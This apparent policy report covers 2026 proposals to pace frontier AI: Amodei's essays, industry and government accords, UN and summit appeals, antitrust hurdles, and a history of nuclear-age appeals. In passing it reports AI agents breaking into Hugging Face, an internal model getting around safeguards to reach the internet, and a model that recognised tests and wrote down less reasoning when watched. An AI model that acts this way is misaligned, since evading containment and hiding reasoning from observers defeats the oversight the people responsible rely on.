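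They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". A company could accept Schulman's suggestion without waiting for the Chinese government, but pacing would need that government's cooperation to meet Sutskever's condition.

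Schulman valued the statement mainly because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. That matters in an assurance game, because a company that sees a rival's chief scientist on the list should be somewhat more confident that the rival would pace too. But signing requires little sacrifice, and most signatories do not decide when their employers train models.

### Amodei's three steps

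Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei asked for actual pacing in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack showed that developers could lose control of groups of agents. He thought a somewhat more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

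The first step Amodei proposed was to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Anthropic committed to this alone. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* describes desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". The evaluators could also publish unfavorable findings, according to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026). Within hours, Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

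Amodei compared these evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also send them away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. By December, Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

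The second step was coordination among companies in democratic countries. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains how this might work. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws above a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before continuing. Companies could also limit the computation they used, the kinds of training they ran, or the use of AI to improve AI.

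The third step was coordination with China, in four levels. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that these rise from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This was a change of emphasis from June's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which, according to The Decoder, Amodei had framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

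The New Indian Express raises two objections to the third step. First, Amodei modelled the speed limit on the American–Soviet arms limitation talks of the 1970s, but satellites can count missiles, while nothing outside a data centre reveals whether it is training a successor model or answering users' questions. Second, he wanted the United States to slow down while tighter chip controls widened its lead. He spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The newspaper cites a game-theoretic preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have this effect.

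Chip controls might still help by giving the leader time to pause safely. But they do little to persuade China that a pause is in its own interest, and they may make it look as if the United States is asking for restraint in order to win.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Amodei acknowledged that "some forms of coordination that would be impactful for pacing are legally challenging". The obstacle is the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat price fixing and bare agreements to limit output as automatically illegal, and Holland & Knight think a safety justification probably would not save a pacing agreement that a court put in that category. The companies would face less legal risk if they funded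 safety research together and each chose its own timetable, but then they would not be coordinating their pace.

An uncomfortable precedent is the Justice Department's 1969 lawsuit against the four big American carmakers and their trade association, which it accused of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled. Like that alleged agreement, a slowdown agreed among AI companies would have rivals develop a technology more slowly, though it would delay something dangerous rather than something that protects the public.

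Informal encouragement from officials would not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and tolerated their price-raising scheme, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Congress would have to provide a clearer exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research ventures more leniently, but Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a more promising model because it gives companies a legal defence for carrying out agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers work together during the pandemic.

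Congress could also impose the same limits on every company by law. This would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because competitors who obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. Companies could ask for such a law together with little antitrust risk, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to government from antitrust claims, even when the petitioners would profit.

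### Who agreed, and what six companies signed

Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", though Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from him. xAI was also the one conspicuous absence among the employers of the July statement's signatories, as Mowshowitz noticed a day after it appeared. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

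Meta's chief scientist signed in July, but on 15 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. Nvidia, whose chips a slowdown might leave idle, had joined the July appeal against a ban on open-source models. Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum, but at most a handful of Microsoft employees signed on the first day in July.

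On 29 September, six days after Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Microsoft was not among them. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He said he would name someone to oversee it.

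These terms concern how a company supervises itself, which is why Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive could sign alongside Amodei. An external auditor resembles the first of Amodei's three steps, though a visiting auditor may see much less than an evaluator with a desk and a laptop at the company. The terms do not address the pace of development or give competitors an antitrust exemption to agree on a pace.

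### From coordination to law

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" on 30 November. This time he put less weight on agreements between companies and asked Congress for five requirements, which would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) sets them out:

- Developers would assess risks before starting to train a frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would make serious incidents public.
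- A government agency or a licensed third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency in charge could extend the wait.
- The authorities could halt the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

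The power to block training matters most if dangerous systems can do harm before release, and the events of the summer suggest they can. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a law covering only public releases would not have applied to it.

The waiting period is the most novel request. It is meant to give people time to study each new model before it speeds up research on its successor. A 90-day wait would allow at most four handovers a year from one major model to the next, however fast the AI researchers work, and a 60-day wait would allow at most six. The real number would be lower because training also takes time. A company could weaken the rule by dividing one large advance into several that each fell below the threshold, or by continuing its research with the previous model. The agency would therefore need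 to know a lot about what happens inside each company.

Mowshowitz supports most of these requirements but doubts they are strong enough. A company could write a risk assessment that technically complied with the law but disclosed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with a California law and a separate policy for its own use.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he says little about international coordination. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research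 as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

The dispute is largely about how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. If it takes several months, the United States can use up part of its lead and Congress can address most of the problem through domestic law, but if it takes a decade, such laws only postpone the problem. Amodei did not give a figure, so it is difficult to tell whether his five requirements are enough.

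Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that they wanted "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that developers would need safeguards in place before crossing each new threshold, and that common standards would keep careful companies from losing out to faster ones.

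Altman and Brockman's proposal goes further than Amodei's proposals in one respect. Amodei argues that developers can build AI safely if they take enough care, but Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals its makers intend, might be "beyond our control" if people could no longer understand it. On that view, a limit would still be needed even if safety research improved. Their proposal is also vaguer. Amodei named a number of days and a power for regulators, while a limit relative to human ability requires someone to measure the gap between AI and humans and decide how large it may become.

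Measurement is a problem for every version of pacing. Nathan Lambert argues in a *ModelTalk* discussion with Schneider and Sun that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI offered a partial answer in November, when it published its models' perplexity figures and suggested using them as a measure for pacing, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Perplexity indicates how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The number is precise, but companies would have to test their models on the same hidden text for a fair comparison. It would also miss much of what a model learns in later training, including skills such as hacking. Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body, which could choose the tests. But if competitors ran it and used it to slow one another down, it would face the same antitrust problem as a direct agreement.

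### Safety or self-interest?

Critics suspect the companies want rules because the rules would protect them. Economists call this regulatory capture. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Schneider and colleagues discuss his response to the September essay, including whether product liability could serve the same purpose.

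The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the charge in detail. Established companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. Strict rules could also hurt open-source developers, who compete with Anthropic and OpenAI by giving models away. The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence. It says METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

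Amodei's November proposals don't fit this theory well. An industry seeking protection would normally want a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits for companies that complied. Amodei instead wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed every rule. His rules would also apply only to companies near the frontier, which spares most start-ups but not a newcomer about to catch up.

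Other requests by Amodei do match his commercial interests. He supported three bills that would tighten export controls on American technology such as AI chips, which would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Il Foglio finds the evaluators, which Anthropic imposed on itself at some cost, more credible than the limits the company wants imposed on rivals. The newspaper also asks whether stopping an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment requires a global agreement on pace. Such an agreement is probably unnecessary for the break-ins alone, since tighter containment, quick reporting and liability would cost less and arrive sooner. But the case for pacing depends mainly on Amodei's other concern, that AI systems may soon improve one another faster than people can check them, and those measures would not address it.

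Another way to test sincerity is to compare what the executives want the law to require with what their companies have done already.

| Measure | Requested for every frontier company | Done voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before training, internal use and release | Anthropic and OpenAI publish risk reports; Google sometimes does |
| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI promised it; Mowshowitz says access falls short |
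| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | 60 to 90 days | Anthropic is trying 14 days |
| Halt to training | An authority can order one | Anthropic postponed a major training run; OpenAI paused its most capable models |

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. The company has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It continued smaller research projects, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says these will make up for some of the delay.

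Its experimental wait of 14 days is less demanding. It would allow up to 26 handovers a year, so it would hardly slow anyone at the current speed of development. The gap between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect whether Amodei is sincere and afraid of falling behind or mainly wants to slow others down. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market flotation eleven days before the essay, and its shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the essay, after falling the week before.

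OpenAI's pause in September was broader, covering both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the company said it created a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused in response to an incident in which an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet. It had earlier paused for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests on its model Astra. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

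## What have heads of government and the United Nations asked for?

In 2023, heads of government began signing joint texts on AI risk at summits where ministers met the heads of AI companies. After the break-ins of 2026, heads of government published more demanding appeals, addressed partly to the AI companies that were asking governments for rules.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that 28 nations, including the United States and China, agreed to work towards "shared agreement and responsibility" about AI risks and to meet again in South Korea and France. Their declaration, quoted in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023), gave developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

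The side agreements were more concrete. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed to "deepen access" to their models so that like-minded governments could help test them before release. Bengio agreed to chair a report on the state of AI science. China did not attend the second day, which Britain reserved for a small group of countries "with shared values".

Ten countries and the European Union joined another statement in Seoul in May 2024, but China is not among the parties listed in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). According to the UK government, leaders in Seoul agreed on a network of public AI safety institutes that would exchange information about models and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". Australia and the United States both joined the statement, yet two years later the Australian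 government learned of the Medicare breach from an email to a bug-report inbox. The institutes' agreement to share information did not help because the company had not told them anything.

The closing statement of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, called for "promoting the coordination of international governance". Sixty countries and organisations signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain declined, as Katz reports in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (2025). Vice President JD Vance had just criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. A British spokesman said only that his government could not agree to every part. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a mild text that covers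 only civil uses of AI.

A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a closing declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives. Both countries have therefore endorsed at least two of the same summit texts, neither of which required them to change anything.

### "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. Støre said that warnings from AI companies' representatives had prompted it, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), also cites AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained access to real-world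 computers. It makes three requests.

It asks companies for "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. Only a legislature can make testing mandatory for all companies, so part of this request falls to the leaders who signed it. The word "deployment" also leaves out internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

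The signatories, who included Albanese, asked governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Albanese's office had heard about the Medicare breach two days earlier, and he had not yet told the public.

The most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The convening power is the unusual part, because governments would meet without waiting for the next summit. This would require someone to set the thresholds and measure the models, including unreleased ones. Hindustan Times' *World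 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call specifies no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a binding testing regime.

The first endorsers were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call by late October.

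The list at the launch included none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia), each of which can veto the Council's resolutions. Absence did not necessarily mean opposition. Britain's foreign secretary endorsed the companies' warnings two days later, and France produced a similar text of its own in November. The United States did object, and Trump and his science adviser explained why that same week.

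Some critics thought the call too slow. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He said the European Union and the United States could already enforce European legislation and existing laws against hacking, and make developers liable. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called for every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on recursive self-improvement. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

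Spielkamp is right about the timing, and a government can enforce its existing laws while it negotiates. But prosecution comes after the damage, and a court in Berlin would have trouble examining a model on a server in California. The call's request for verification is meant to address the second problem.

### The executives address the Security Council

At the June summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, Altman had already proposed an "international forum" that would set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and let nations cooperate, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Their joint statement was much narrower. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity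 experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Their priorities differed. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries", while South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried more about who would share in the benefits. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to be able to audit models, but he also said that France intended to compete in the race to build them.

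Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any global arrangement for controlling AI, according to Global Times. He said he intended to promote the technology, not restrain it, but that his government would watch it closely.

The Security Council met the next day. France used its turn as Council president to convene the first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI spreads expertise that people can use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks as well as for peaceful work.

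Amodei, Altman and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, addressed the members. Amodei asked states to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both wanted the world to prevent any one company or country from holding too much of AI's power.

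British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband replied that the executives "are right" to say that preventing disaster could not be left to them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to choose their own technology and promote open-source models.

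Kratsios, for the United States, opposed global governance whoever took part, while China's Fu mainly objected to rival blocs and dominance by other powers. An agreement against AI-designed biological weapons might satisfy both, because two governments could make it without creating a world authority or a bloc of allies. Checking that companies complied would be harder. Trump's speech did not rule out bilateral contact, and on 25 September his government announced the incident channel with Beijing.

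### What the UN's panel and dialogue can do

The General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and assess existing research. Its reports can inform policy but may not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies and others. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

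The panel published its first thematic brief the same day Stubb and Støre launched their call. In it, the panel examined the Hugging Face attack and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Such a brief gives governments without their own AI institutes an account of the danger written by neither a company nor a rival power.

But the panel cannot demand a company's records or inspect a model. Guterres "encourage[d]" experts from frontier companies to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), but he could do little more. Lula complained that the companies were bypassing both the panel and the UN. Almost any country can speak in the dialogue, including the many that the G7 and the safety institutes' network leave out, but the dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Nor can it summon states in an emergency,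 which the institution that Stubb and Støre proposed would be able to do.

### Paris, Bridgetown and Manchester

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the shared aim as AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the leaders of eight countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, along with the US Treasury secretary and executives of seven companies. It mentions no Chinese representative.

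The September call had asked companies to act, but this time companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The text divides the work as follows.

| Who | What they promise |
|---|---|
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limits and known risks; allow qualified independent experts to evaluate models; build ways to shut models down; strengthen internal oversight |
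| Governments | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers; clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |
| Both | Agree on a common framework for evaluation; publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository; improve early warning and incident reporting |

The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. They would build on the work of the institutes' network from Seoul, which has since been renamed.

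A shutdown mechanism helps only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network about a week after its agents first broke into Hugging Face. The promise of early warning matters more, but the signatories agreed only to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the French Center for AI Safety, which helped organise the Red Lines campaign, thought the text was too weak.

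In a later video message to a summit in Bridgetown, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, and that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market.

The UN and Barbados hosted that summit in November. At its close, Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to FinanzNachrichten. He called it "a common foundation for AI safety" and said that power was moving from governments to a few companies and individuals. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that only governments willing to legislate could rein in that concentration of power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also wanted it to spread faster in poorer countries. Guterres's request is modest, since states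 can begin discussions without agreeing on anything. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made his own proposal on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four "guardrails":

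- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". He telephoned Hassabis two days before his announcement, and Axios reported in early December that Hassabis endorsed the idea of a global pact.

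Burnham based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute, though "highly uncertain", wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

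If humans must always keep control, and nobody can show that they would keep control of the next generation of systems, then developers should not build those systems yet. The first guardrail and the letter together imply this if taken literally, but Burnham's guardrails include no pause or speed limit. A government could endorse the principle and still disagree with him about how much evidence of control a developer must produce before going ahead, and the hard negotiation would start with that question.

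The compact would also arrive too late for the period covered by Amodei's September warning, which was about runaway agents in the next 6 to 12 months. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the dates of the Manchester summit as 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, and his institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. But G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, so the compact would need the consent of a president who has rejected global control.

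### Could the middle powers set the terms?

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr think other countries need not wait for the two AI superpowers. Their essay, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and safety testing before deployment. These countries would also pool research money, share testing facilities and run a common incident-reporting system.

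Whether a company would comply depends on what governments ask of it. To use invented figures, a company that makes a profit of $20 billion a year in their markets would accept tests and audits that cost it $1 billion. It would still comply if some governments dropped out, as long as the remaining markets were worth more than $1 billion to it. But it would give up the markets rather than accept a long delay in research that it expected to cost it $50 billion because a rival would overtake it. This example suggests that market access is a better tool for imposing tests than for slowing the race.

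The European Union already uses this tool in its AI Act, which requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A buyer's rules are harder to apply to models that a company never sells, such as the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. The coalition could make access for a company's other products depend on how it handles its internal models, but it would need inspectors inside American laboratories to check compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators might help, but it is voluntary.

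Washington can also cut off supply. In June, days before the G7 met, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline to comply. Governments that want to use these models to find flaws in their own software might hesitate to refuse them. Macron replied that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could switch it off at any moment. The risk of losing customers gives American companies a reason to oppose such cut-offs, but those customers have few equally capable alternatives. China's open-source models are another problem for the coalition, because there is no sale to block once anyone can download a model.

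Some argue that no AI agreement will hold without Washington and Beijing. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. If the middle powers slowed American developers while Chinese ones carried on, the American government would have a strong reason to help its companies escape the rules. Hassabis said in June 2025 that only international cooperation would be meaningful, but that it looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to Hindustan Times' *Global cooperation on AI necessary but 'difficult' in today's geopolitical context*.

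That argument is convincing for pacing and for military AI, where one power's restraint achieves little without the other's. It is weaker for testing and incident reporting. Australia would have benefited from a rule requiring OpenAI to report the Medicare breach within a day, even if China had not adopted it. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to bring a common safety agenda and clear red lines to the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, partly to push the United States and China to strengthen their own safeguards.

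## What did scientists ask of leaders in the nuclear age?

Støre compared his proposed AI institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was part of an earlier effort to control a dangerous technology. Physicists began writing to heads of government about nuclear weapons in 1939, six years before anyone built one. Like many who now sign appeals about AI, they understood the technology before most politicians did, and some were building it.

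### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in the United States, feared that Germany would be the first to build a uranium bomb. In the summer of 1939 he asked his friend Albert Einstein to help him send a warning. They considered writing to the Belgian queen mother, whom Einstein knew, because the Belgian Congo was the most important source of uranium. According to the University of Washington Information School, they decided against writing to foreign governments on the eve of war and chose President Franklin Roosevelt instead.

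In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, though they might be too heavy to carry by air. He suggested "some permanent contact maintained between the Administration and the group of physicists". Someone the president trusted would brief government departments, secure uranium ore and find money for experiments, from private donors if necessary. The proposal covered only one country and did not include talks with a rival.

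Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt, handed him the letter on 11 October, according to the US National Archives' notes on Einstein's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939). Roosevelt set up a committee, but its first grant was only $6,000. The large American bomb programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, began about two years later, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. The letter therefore helped to start the project but was not its only cause.

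Einstein's letter did very well by the six steps for appeals, since Roosevelt received it, answered it and changed what the government did. But it asked him to pursue an advantage, while most later appeals asked leaders to give one up. The new contact between government and physicists did not include Einstein. The Nuclear Museum reports that the authorities refused him security clearance in 1940 because of his pacifism. It also reports that the German programme he had warned about never came close to producing a bomb.

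### Bohr's plan to tell Stalin

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had explained much of the structure of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in Britain that the Allies were building an atomic bomb. In a 1964 lecture, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, described how Bohr responded (edited by Meade, 2023, in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Bohr expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down and an arms race to follow. He wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk to Joseph Stalin about the bomb before it existed, while their countries were still allies. He also wanted the Soviet Union to share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and every country to open its laboratories and factories to the others.

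Bohr relied on friends to reach Roosevelt and Winston Churchill. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took his ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944 and found him interested. John Anderson, the British minister in charge of the project, approached Churchill, who was not pleased. Bohr met Churchill on 16 May, but Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, had not prepared Churchill for the meeting, and Bohr had little chance to speak.

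Six days later, Bohr (1944) tried again in a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*. He described the huge American factories and compared his colleagues favourably with alchemists. He mentioned possible "competition about the formidable weapon", but never named the Soviet Union or proposed approaching it, so a reader who did not already know what he wanted would not have learned it from the letter.

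Bohr was clearer in his 3 July memorandum for Roosevelt, where he argued that without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He later made that passage public in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). He also argued that governments could judge each other's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede. Early talks could give governments the reassurance they need to cooperate in an assurance game.

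Roosevelt met Bohr on 26 August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. He wrote to Roosevelt on 7 September, in a letter that a Soviet physics journal later printed in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985). Bohr pointed out that physicists everywhere knew the basic principles of the bomb, and that any leak about American progress had probably spurred on other countries. He suggested that scientists who had worked together before the war might help explain to each other what was at stake without giving away secrets.

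Less than two weeks later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short note on "Tube Alloys", the code name for the bomb. In the note (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944), they rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" with a view to an international agreement. Bohr had suggested only a private conversation with one ally. The two leaders also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

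*Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), written three days later, helps to explain the misunderstanding. It describes a meeting at which Roosevelt wanted to know how far Bohr had been let into the project and how Frankfurter had heard of it. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb at once, use it to threaten Germany and keep the peace through Anglo-American control. That is nearly the reverse of what Bohr had written. Bush was a potential ally for Bohr, since he worried that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia. He didn't raise this concern at the meeting because Cherwell was in the room.

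The note rejecting him was hard to find. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, so the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Bohr had written a second memorandum in March, which Roosevelt may never have read. In it he warned that if the Allies waited until they were far ahead, their approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

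### The Chicago scientists

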